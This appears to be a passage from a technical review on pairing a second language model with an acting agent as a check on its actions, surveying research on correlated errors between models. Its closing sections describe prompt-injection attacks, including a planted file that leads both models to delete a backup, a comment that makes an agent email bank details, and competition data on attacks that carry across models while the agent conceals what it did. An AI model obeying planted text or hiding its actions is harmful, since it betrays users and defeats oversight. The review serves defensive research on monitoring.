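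Applied to actions, this would be a kind of review, because the checking model reads the proposal. But the model never gives a verdict, so a plausible explanation could sway the result only if it were part of the text the model reads. Gorbett and Jana also tried asking the checking model whether the answer was right and recording its probability of saying yes. That did hardly better than chance on MMLU and trivia (0.51 to 0.53) and reached 0.60 on mathematics. Today's large models would surely do better, but this is a poor result for the simplest version of review.

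Averaging over tokens could be a serious weakness for tool calls. Suppose a call has 50 tokens, and the checking model gives 49 of them a probability of 0.95 and the other, the word "include" where it predicted "exclude", a probability of 0.01. The score is 1.15, compared with 1.05 if all 50 tokens had a probability of 0.95. A slightly unusual folder name could easily raise the score by the same amount. Looking at the most surprising tokens would be more sensible.

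*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the predictions of a small Qwen3 model and a much larger one at every token of the small model's solutions to mathematics problems. The average of the 100 largest differences in a solution predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.77 on one test and 0.85 on another, compared with 0.72 and 0.82 for the small model's own entropy. The largest differences came early, at the tokens that determine a solution's approach. Both models belong to one family, so the gain comes from the larger model's ability and is little evidence about the value of independence.

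### Comparing separate answers

The separate-proposal design corresponds to a simpler method, in which both models answer the question and software checks whether the answers match. Gorbett and Jana included this as a baseline, and it beat both of their own scores on all four tests. For pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, its mean AUROC was 0.76 on MMLU, 0.78 and 0.79 on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 0.90 on GSM8K. They prefer their own method because it takes much less computation, as the checking model doesn't have to write anything. That saving matters for a chatbot with millions of users, but the computation needed for a second answer is trivial when an agent is about to delete a database.

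Because this test has only two outcomes, the formula above converts its AUROC into the share of wrong answers flagged minus the share of right answers flagged, which is closer to a measure of a gate's performance. This difference was 80 percentage points on GSM8K but only 51 on MMLU. One likely reason is that MMLU has just three wrong options per question, so two models that are both wrong will often match (m is higher), whereas a mathematics problem has no limit to its possible wrong answers. Another possible reason is that many of the GSM8K pairs had a far better checking model. Tool calls, like mathematics problems, can be wrong in many ways, so two wrong models are less likely to match unless something in the request leads both to the same mistake.

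Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, made the comparison with self-agreement fairer by using ten answers for each method. One method took all ten from a single model, while the other took two from each of five models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters and came from different developers. The software turned each answer into a vector and measured how similar the answers were.

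They split the average difference between one model's answers and the others' into two parts: how much the model's own answers vary, which self-agreement measures, and the difference that remains between models. The second part worked best at separating right from wrong answers in the cases where self-agreement fails. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, the wrong ones clearly differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did.

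The total difference, the quantity closest to what a gate measures, detected wrong answers better than self-agreement on average on all ten tests. The AUROC rose by 0.13 to 0.15 on three of them, including translation and questions that require combining several facts. Gains were smaller on school mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

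Xue and colleagues found gains of similar size with a single checking model. They tested 20 pairs made from five models on three sets of factual questions. With the strongest checking model, Llama-3-70B, the best AUROC was 0.07 to 0.10 higher than with self-agreement alone.

The two studies differ on when to consult the second model. Xue and colleagues save money by accepting answers with very high self-agreement, rejecting those with very low self-agreement, and consulting the second model only about the rest. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this skips the confident errors. The objection seems decisive for a gate, because a checking model is needed mainly to catch errors that the acting model makes every time. The savings are also modest, since Xue and colleagues still had to consult the second model on 72% to 87% of questions to keep 95% of the gain.

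*DISCOUQ* (Jiang, 2026) compared two five-member committees. One consisted of five copies of Qwen3.5-27B with different instructions, such as to argue against the obvious answer. In the other, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B replaced two of the copies. The size of the majority better predicted whether the majority was right in the mixed committee. The AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on questions about common misconceptions and from 0.65 to 0.68 on yes-or-no reasoning questions.

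The mixed committee disagreed less often, on 46% of the reasoning questions instead of 53%, but its disagreements were more informative about which answers were wrong. Jiang suggests that the weaker model tends to go along with the majority, but the members couldn't see each other's answers. Llama was apparently given two roles, one of which was to argue against the obvious answer, and it may have done so less persistently than the model it replaced.

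### Accuracy of matching and differing answers

An engineer can't tell from an AUROC how much to trust an answer when the models agree. That requires separate accuracy figures for matching and differing answers, and few studies of language models report both.

*HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring how well disagreement detects wrong answers. Its system first asks Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B separately and stops if their answers match. On MMLU, the answers matched on 80% of the questions, and 92% of the matching answers were right. The system sent the other questions to a debate between the two models and, if that failed, to a vote with additional models. Even then, it got only 64% of the debated questions and 62% of the voted ones right. The two models' original answers to those questions were probably less accurate, but the paper doesn't give their accuracy.

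The matching answers were more accurate, but there were many more of them. The two models agreed on a wrong answer for 6.3% of all questions, and these cases made up nearly half of the system's final errors. Better debates or votes could not have removed any of these errors, because the system did not recheck matching answers.

The published figures from two other studies allow similar estimates. The estimate for Gorbett and Jana combines each model's accuracy with the AUROC for matching answers. The estimate for Ding combines the number of shared wrong answers with the rate at which gpt-4.1 and the Claude models agreed (48% to 63%).

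| Models | Test | Right when answering alone | Right when the answers match | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | School mathematics | 84% and 90% | about 97–99% | Gorbett and Jana |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B | MMLU | 77% and 78% | 92% | Liu and colleagues |
| gpt-4.1 and one of three Claude models | GPQA | 48% for gpt-4.1 | about 55–79% | Ding |

Answers were more accurate when the models agreed in every case, but how reliable the matching answers were depended heavily on how hard the questions were. Matching answers were almost always right on school mathematics, but between a fifth and almost half were wrong on graduate science. An engineer who learned to trust matches on routine requests would be badly misled on the few difficult ones, where a mistake is also likely to be serious.

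### Why agreement is weaker evidence

In the earlier worked example, 5% of the acting model's proposals are wrong. The two models' proposals differ on about 111 of 1,000 actions, and the acting model is wrong on 35 of those, or 32%. They match on about 889, and 15 of those are wrong, or 1.7%. A mismatch multiplies the odds of an error by about nine, but a match divides them by only about three, because both models can make the same error.

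Even so, two out of three alarms in this example are false, so a mismatch is a good reason to review an action but not to reject it.

Agreement between models may be stronger evidence of a right answer when they reached it by different reasoning. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents decide whether to remove each of 600 social-media comments, and compared their decisions with how much human annotators had disagreed about the same comments. Human disagreement averaged 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the agents agreed for different reasons, and 0.64 when they agreed for similar reasons. This result is only suggestive, because just 24 comments fell into the second group and all the agents were copies of one model.

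### When disagreement means little

A mismatch is weak evidence of an error if the checking model is often wrong. On GSM8K, Gorbett and Jana found that Qwen2.5-7B got 90% of the problems right and Qwen2.5-0.5B only 24%. When the larger model checks the smaller one, comparing their answers detects errors almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97. If the smaller model checks the larger one instead, most alarms are false. Both models can be right on at most 24 of 100 problems, so the smaller model disagrees with at least 66 of the larger model's 90 right answers. The larger model makes only 10 errors, so at least 66 of every 76 alarms, or about 87%, are false.

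A moderately weaker model can still help detect errors. Hamidieh and colleagues improved the detection of Mistral-7B's errors with a checking model less than half its size, although larger checking models helped more. Xue and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B could help check the much stronger Llama-3-70B, but that detection improved less when they consulted it on every question than when they consulted it on only some. A gate is less able to consult a weaker model selectively, because its decision usually depends on the comparison alone. It therefore makes sense to use a checking model about as capable as the acting model.

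Disagreement is also a weaker sign of error when a question has several right answers. In tests by Hamidieh and colleagues, the remaining difference between models was worst at detecting errors in summaries of news articles, since two good summaries can have little in common. It was best on translation and on questions about a given text, where the models nearly always gave the same answer when they were right and different answers when they were wrong. Across the tests, the more the models' right answers overlapped, the better disagreement detected errors (correlation 0.72).

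Requests for actions probably fall between translation and summarization in how many acceptable responses they allow. "Delete backup 14" leaves about as much freedom as a translation, while "free up some space" is closer to a summary. The same pair of models could therefore work well as a check on specific requests but block too many acceptable actions when requests are open-ended.

Sometimes neither model has made a mistake, because people disagree about the right answer too. In the study by Wawer and Chudziak, the five agents were instructed to prioritize different values, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and disagreed about 458 of the 600 comments. Human annotators also disagreed far more about those comments than about most of the others. The paper treats such cases as ones to pass to a person or clarify with more context, without assuming that any agent was wrong.

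## Errors shared by models from different laboratories

Most measurements of how often models from different laboratories make the same mistake use exam questions. Two models built by different companies share far more errors than chance would produce, but the amount varies so much from pair to pair that knowing which companies built them does little to predict it.

### How often wrong answers match

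*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, using two leaderboards and a résumé-rating task the researchers designed. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm includes answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. In the résumé task, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand.

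For each pair of models on the leaderboards, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This rate is m in the joint error formula, measured here on exam questions. On Helm it averaged 60%. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. The Helm average is close to the 50–71% that Ding found between gpt-4.1 and three Claude models. The résumé task had no answer options, so the researchers compared how far each model's ratings differed from human ratings. For models from different companies, these differences had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.65.

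Kim and colleagues then estimated how much sharing a company or base architecture raised the matching rate. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points. An average pair that shared neither still matched about 40% of the time on Hugging Face, three times the chance rate. Replacing a closely related checking model with an unrelated one would cut m by about a quarter on Hugging Face, but changing company would hardly affect it on Helm.

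More accurate models also chose the same wrong answers more often, even after controlling for company and architecture. On Helm, the rate of matching wrong answers was about 14 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Some pairs of models made nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A gate made from this pair would have missed nearly every case in which both were wrong.

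Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity over all answers, including the right ones. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies as the real pair would agree. If those accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has k options, it is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1). Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, both would be right on 49% and choose the same wrong option on another 3%, so their expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree no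 more than chance predicts. When a model gives a probability for every option, the measure uses those probabilities instead of only the top answer, so a 51–49 split counts differently from near certainty.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. κ rose clearly with accuracy on both sets of questions.

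In one study, nine models judged written answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even when accuracy was equal. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) also links overlapping failures to overly favourable judgements, and finds such overlap between models with no common lineage. A reviewing model from another laboratory can therefore still be too lenient towards a proposed action if it tends to make the same mistakes as the model proposing it.

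### When every model is wrong

A company can't avoid an error that every available model makes by switching to a different checking model. Chen measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, from MATH-500, a mathematics test without multiple-choice answers. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was 2.3%.

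That underestimate doesn't affect a gate with two models, but any two of the 67 models are both wrong on at least those 17 problems. Some of these shared failures may not be real errors. The best model scored only 84%, which is low for a test that leading models had nearly mastered by 2025. The grading software may have rejected some correct answers because of how the models wrote them. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model fail the same problem.

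The format of the questions made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. In the multiple-choice version of GPQA Diamond, a graduate science test, Chen found no question that all 52 models got wrong. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five language models grade the written answers. Every model failed the same 10 questions, or 12.7% of the 79 (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. Similarly, when 18 models wrote programs for 63 hard programming problems, all of them failed the same five.

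Multiple choice reduces the all-wrong rate because some models guess right. If twenty models guess at random among four options, the chance that all twenty miss is 0.3%. But, as noted earlier, multiple choice also makes wrong answers more likely to match. Actions resemble written answers more than multiple-choice ones. Two models choosing actions may therefore both be wrong more often than multiple-choice results suggest, but choose the same wrong action less often. Chen's results show only the first effect, because they don't include how often wrong written answers matched.

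In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as right. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 290 of those, so on 29 pairs all nine chose the same wrong label. On the other 22 of the 51 pairs, they split between the two wrong labels, so a gate comparing all nine would have detected the disagreement.

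Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

Here n is the number of models and ρ̄ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With a correlation of 0.391, nine models are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The same formula gave 5.79 for human annotators. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs they judged, and the best single model on 71.8%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a slightly better result, with ten open-weight judges equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

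The average error rate and correlation imply that when one of Kohli's models was wrong, another was also wrong about 59% of the time. This figure is more useful for a gate than the number of effective votes. Many of these errors are debatable, because Kohli took a third of the sentence pairs from those on which people disagreed most, so a model could be counted as wrong for agreeing with a large minority.

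Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, after giving 15 models 305 four-option questions. On average, 87% of the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option. This can't be compared directly with the 60% on Helm, because it appears to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, which is always at least as high as the share of matching pairs. For example, if nine out of ten failing models choose the same option, the first figure is 90% but only 80% of the pairs match. Questions that only one model got wrong would also raise the average, if it includes them, because each would count as 100%. Even so, the overlap was large enough that a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

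Results from translation are more encouraging. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of the 150 passages with a major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation, and none had one in all four. But the study checked only translations that an automatic measure had flagged as unusual, so some errors that look unique to one model may also appear in other models' unflagged translations.

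### What mixing model families buys

Asking a different model helps much more than asking the same one again, but choosing one from a different family adds a smaller benefit. The table compares average error correlations.

| Closely related | Correlation | Less closely related | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers from one model | 0.80 | Six models of similar accuracy | 0.42 | Chen |
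| Two judges that differ only in the random seed used in training | 0.36–0.39 | Different judges | 0.24 | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* |
| Same family, mixed questions | 0.53 | Different families | 0.46 | Chen |
| Same family, harder questions | 0.40 | Different families | 0.38 | Chen |
| Same family, true-or-false claims | 0.36 | Different families | 0.26 | Gorbett and colleagues |

The last row comes from the most direct test of whether mixing families reduces shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues used 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. For this comparison they used *linear probes* instead of the models' written answers. These are simple classifiers trained to classify claims as true or false from a model's internal activations.

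The correlation was lower across families than within them (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, at 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, the correlation was again lower across families (0.35 versus 0.42), while shared acceptance was slightly higher (8.9% versus 8.4%).

As the joint error formula shows, models that are often wrong will share many errors by chance, even if they come from different families. Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left these families out, the part of shared acceptance due to correlation was 4.9% for same-family pairs and 3.8% for mixed pairs, while the part expected from independent errors was 4.9% and 5.1%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%,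 so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether it crossed families. Among models of similar size, the difference in correlation between same-family and mixed pairs could have been due to chance.

Mixing families should help more when errors are rare, as in the earlier worked example, where the acting model is wrong on 5% of actions and the checking model on 10%. If ρ fell from 0.36 to 0.26, both would be wrong on 22 actions in 1,000 instead of 28.5, a reduction of almost a quarter. But if the checking model from the other family were wrong on 16% of actions instead of 10%, the advantage would disappear. The calculation assumes that ρ would fall as much between today's strongest models as it did between these open ones, which has not been tested.

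A family name may be too crude a measure of how different two models are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measure the difference from the models' writing. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program, which shrinks text by finding repeated patterns. Two responses with a similar structure take up less space compressed together than separately. If they take 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, for example, the distance between them is (150 − 100)/120, or 0.42.

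The length of the responses and the characters they use also affect this distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of each response, measured the distances again and subtracted the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the shuffled text. The remainder reflects how the models order and structure their responses.

Pairs of models with a larger remaining distance chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. After the researchers controlled for accuracy and similarity in meaning, the correlation was negative on all ten and averaged −0.22. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors after the researchers controlled for structure. They also had groups of five models vote on answers. Groups selected for structural difference gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other groups of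 equal accuracy.

This result is compatible with the one from Gorbett and colleagues. They compared the total number of shared errors, which depends heavily on accuracy, while Tieman and Markou compared models at equal accuracy and still found a modest effect. The benefit may be smaller for a gate than for a vote. When at least four of the five models had to agree, the more diverse groups answered fewer questions but were no more accurate on those they answered. A gate also requires agreement, so using a more diverse pair might mainly cause it to hold more actions.

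### Why models make the same mistakes

Laboratories reveal little about how they train their models, so most evidence about causes is indirect.

The usual explanation for shared errors is overlapping training data. Large models learn from much of the same public web, and a falsehood that is common there could end up in all of them. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that models from four families made similar errors about the properties of writing systems, such as how far a script represents sounds. The study infers from the pattern of errors that shared web text is the cause, but nobody tested this by changing the training data.

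In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. The paper gives shared data as one possible reason. But part of the correlation arises because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no false beliefs.

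*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. The average errors of two models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than other models. This suggests that the cause is either common to all developers or in the questions themselves, but the study can't distinguish between shared training text, peculiarities of the questions, and mistakes in the answer key.

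Training on other models' outputs could also spread errors between laboratories. A common source would explain the nearly identical mistakes of text-unicorn and Palmyra, but there is no public evidence of one. The *LEAP* experiment described earlier gives clearer evidence that training on other models' outputs makes models more alike, although it didn't count shared mistakes separately. It is unknown how much of the overlap between commercial models comes from such training.

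Somewhat better evidence points to similar *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a model to answer requests the way they want. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put open-ended questions to 105 models from more than twenty laboratories and found that they converged on the same words. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to one question. When asked for a condiment, models answered mustard in 91% of the cases where they didn't say ketchup. Some developers publish copies of a model from successive stages of training, and comparing these copies showed when the common answers appeared. The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers.

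Goel and colleagues also found that the similarity of models' errors rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary tests suggested that using a different architecture, Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

None of the one-word answers is a mistake, but the same habit could be harmful when a request is vague. If an engineer writes "delete the old backups" and both models have learned the same default meaning of "old", they will choose the same backups and the gate will detect no disagreement.

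Some apparent errors are faults in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions. All 37 missed the same 160 questions, though they often chose different wrong answers. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of those seven, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right. Bradley considers such questions exceptional, and they can't account for most of the overlap, since every pair of models missed at least 994 of the same questions.

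The five Colombian law questions that every model missed show a wider range of causes. In two, the right answer was an option like "both" or "none", but the models preferred a specific one. One required a document that the models hadn't received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. A missing document could also cause a shared error in the backup example. If neither model has the note explaining how the nightly copies depend on January's, both may delete the January copy, and a more diverse pair would not solve the problem.

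Wrong answers also differ in how tempting they are. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension questions without the passages, 1,200 times each with the options shuffled. On three of them it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The chance rate of one third for the Helm results applies only if all wrong options are equally tempting. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models that are both wrong will match 54% of the time. Much of the observed 60% could therefore come from tempting options rather than a connection between the models.

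A preference for certain answer letters is a less likely explanation. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found such a preference across 24 models, but it depended almost entirely on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Kohli's nine models shared a more relevant bias towards seeing contradictions. On the sentence pairs that all nine got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were wrongly choosing "contradiction". An agent could have a comparable bias towards acting instead of asking, and comparing it with a second model that had the same bias would not reveal the problem.

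### How much difficulty explains

Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts shared errors whenever some inputs are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested how much of the overlap on the two leaderboards could be explained by difficulty. They used a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each model. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

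But the difficulty estimates came from the same models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models' errors no longer seemed related, because any question they all got wrong looked like a hard one. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors, so a statistical fit alone can't establish that difficulty is the cause.

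Kohli used a separate measure of difficulty, based on how much people disagreed about each sentence pair. It explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy independent votes would have achieved, and a finer version explained 13.5%. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a sentence pair that people find easy may still be hard for every model.

Two models may share an error because the request was hard or because they learned from the same text. The cause does not affect the catch rate, but it matters when a company decides how to fix the problem. A checking model from another laboratory might not share an error that comes from one developer's training, but it will probably share one that comes from a misleading request. In that case, clarifying the request or supplying missing information is likely to help more.

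### Whether stronger models make more similar errors

Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes on multiple-choice questions. In Nogueira et al.'s study of generated code, however, the stronger models shared fewer errors with the others. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reported a similar result after testing twelve models on common-sense questions in which a prominent detail suggests the wrong answer. Failures overlapped most among the weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7's failures were the least like other models'.

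The studies probably disagree largely because they measure different things. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and checked whether the answers matched. The studies of code and common sense measured whether models failed on the same items. As models improve, one of these measures can rise while the other falls.

A hypothetical test has 1,000 sound four-option questions and 20 for which the answer key is wrong. Every model answers those 20 correctly, so all of those answers are marked wrong. On the sound questions, the models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options.

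| | Two weak models | Two strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the sound questions | 40% | 5% |
| Sound questions both get wrong | 160 | 2.5 |
| Matching wrong answers on those | 53 | 0.8 |
| Matching "wrong" answers, including the 20 faulty questions | 73 | 21 |
| Share of joint errors that match | 41% | 93% |

The strong models seem far more alike than the weak ones when judged by the matching rate, although they have fewer matching errors in total and are no more closely related. A tempting wrong option that fools even the best models would also make them seem more alike, but those errors would be real.

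This can't be the whole explanation, because CAPA includes right answers and corrects for accuracy, and Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. Models that fail often will also share more failures by chance, which may explain part of the pattern in the common-sense study. The Colombian law results don't settle the matter either. The strongest models there formed a group regardless of developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet, but the grouping was based on agreement over all the questions, and models that get nearly everything right are bound to agree.

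With stronger models, a gate will most likely let fewer bad actions through but catch a smaller share of the bad actions attempted. If the acting model's errors fell from 50 to 10 per 1,000 actions and the gate's catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, missed errors would fall from 15 to 5. Those five would be harder to find, because no pairing of similar models would expose them.

### Choosing a checking model

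A checking model's accuracy should usually take priority over its diversity. In the worked example, with ρ at 0.3, both models are wrong on 24.6 actions in 1,000. Cutting the checking model's error rate from 10% to 5% would reduce this to about 16.8, if ρ stayed the same. Reducing ρ to 0.2 instead would reduce it to about 18.1. A more accurate checking model also raises fewer false alarms. Lower correlation slightly increases false alarms, because more of the checking model's errors then occur on actions the acting model got right.

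If two candidate models are similarly accurate, it makes sense to choose the one whose mistakes on the company's own requests differ more from the acting model's. The catch rate depends only on requests that the acting model gets wrong, so a company can start by collecting those. It would then give each candidate the same requests and context, and count how often it proposes the same wrong action. A separate sample of requests that the acting model handled correctly would show how many false alarms to expect.

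With 100 past errors, a measured catch rate of 70% has a margin of about nine percentage points either way. That is precise enough to reject a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, but not to choose between candidates that catch 70% and 75%. The measured rate will also be too high if the collection contains only errors that someone noticed, because people may also overlook the mistakes that every model makes.

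## Malicious instructions that every model reads

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which someone plants text in a web page, email or file so that an agent will mistake it for an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the model, because the agent fetches the text itself during its ordinary work. In an example from *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a planted comment leads an agent to email suppliers' bank details to a stranger, while the user sees only a completed checklist. Such attacks work because, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text.

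Suppose an attacker in the backup example puts a text file in the backup folder. The file describes deleting the January copy as part of the company's normal clean-up procedure. When the engineer asks for the old backups to be deleted, the acting model reads the file and proposes deleting the January copy. The checking model has to work from the same information, so it reads the file too. If the file also misleads the checking model, the proposals match and the gate allows the deletion.

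Models from different laboratories already make many of the same mistakes by accident, but an attacker can cause shared mistakes deliberately. Both models are commercial products, so the attacker can test a text on them in advance and use it only if both comply. The text also specifies the action, so two models that follow it will probably propose the same one, which puts m close to 1. A gate's catch rate on ordinary errors is therefore a poor predictor of its catch rate on injections.

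### How often one attack works on several models

Image classifiers had a similar weakness long before anyone built agents from language models. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that people couldn't see the change, yet a neural network misclassified them. Networks with a different design or different training pictures also misclassified many of the altered pictures.

The largest tests on agents are two public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company, in which people tried to make agents misbehave in simulated settings. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers the first, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Participants succeeded in 27.1% of sessions when they planted text in data, compared with 5.7% when they typed messages directly to the agent. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models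 tended to work on the others too. One text, reused with only the requested task changed, caused violations in 45–58% of the scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on one model each from Cohere and Meta.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give more detailed figures from the second competition, which used only planted text. Its 464 participants attacked 13 models from late 2025. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

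| Model the attack first worked on | Attacks | Success on other models | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% | over 10% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | over 10% on every model except Opus | 1–5% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models | 0% |

If Opus were the acting model and any of the others checked it, the gate would stop only about 19–56% of the attacks that had worked on Opus. If Qwen acted and Opus checked it, the gate would stop almost every attack that people had developed against Qwen. But this gate is no safer than one where Opus acts and Qwen checks, because both contain the same two models, and an attacker who knows this will start from a text that works on Opus.

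Such a gate is therefore only a little harder to fool than its more resistant member. About one attempt in 200 succeeded against Opus alone. If 44–81% of those attacks also fool the checking model, roughly one in 250 to 450 would succeed against the pair. Adding a model from another laboratory gives a lot of protection against a deliberate attacker when a strong model joins a weak one, but little when a weak model joins a strong one.

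Some features of the competition probably make these transfer rates too high. Participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on others, and they saw the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely see. Each attack ran only once per model, and it often failed when rerun even on the model it had originally worked on.

Other features make the rates too low as estimates of the risk to a gate. Nobody was trying to write a text that would fool two particular models at once. An attack also usually counted as successful only if the agent's final reply concealed what had happened, but a gate has to stop the harmful action either way. About half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions and a quarter of Opus's met the concealment condition.

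Newer models may resist attacks better. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, followed 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of that gap may be because no participant had attacked Gemini 3 Pro directly. Across the competition, models' scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to their resistance, and the relationship could have been due to chance.

The organisers also found a group of 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that such texts may exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions. If so, these weaknesses are closely tied to the ability that makes the models useful, and switching suppliers won't remove them.

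### What Byzantine fault tolerance assumes

The theory of *Byzantine fault tolerance*, which goes back to work by Lamport and colleagues in 1982, shows how a group can reach sound decisions even if some of its members lie. deVadoss and Artzt take the voting rule they apply to AI from this theory. The theory also seems to support adding more models.

Under that rule, a group of 3f + 1 members can tolerate f faulty ones if it acts only when at least 2f + 1 agree. With four members, one may be faulty and three have to agree. Any two groups of three from those four share at least two members, and at most one of those is faulty. Two conflicting actions could therefore be approved only if an honest member supported both, which an honest member doesn't do. If the faulty member doesn't take part, the other three can still reach a decision.

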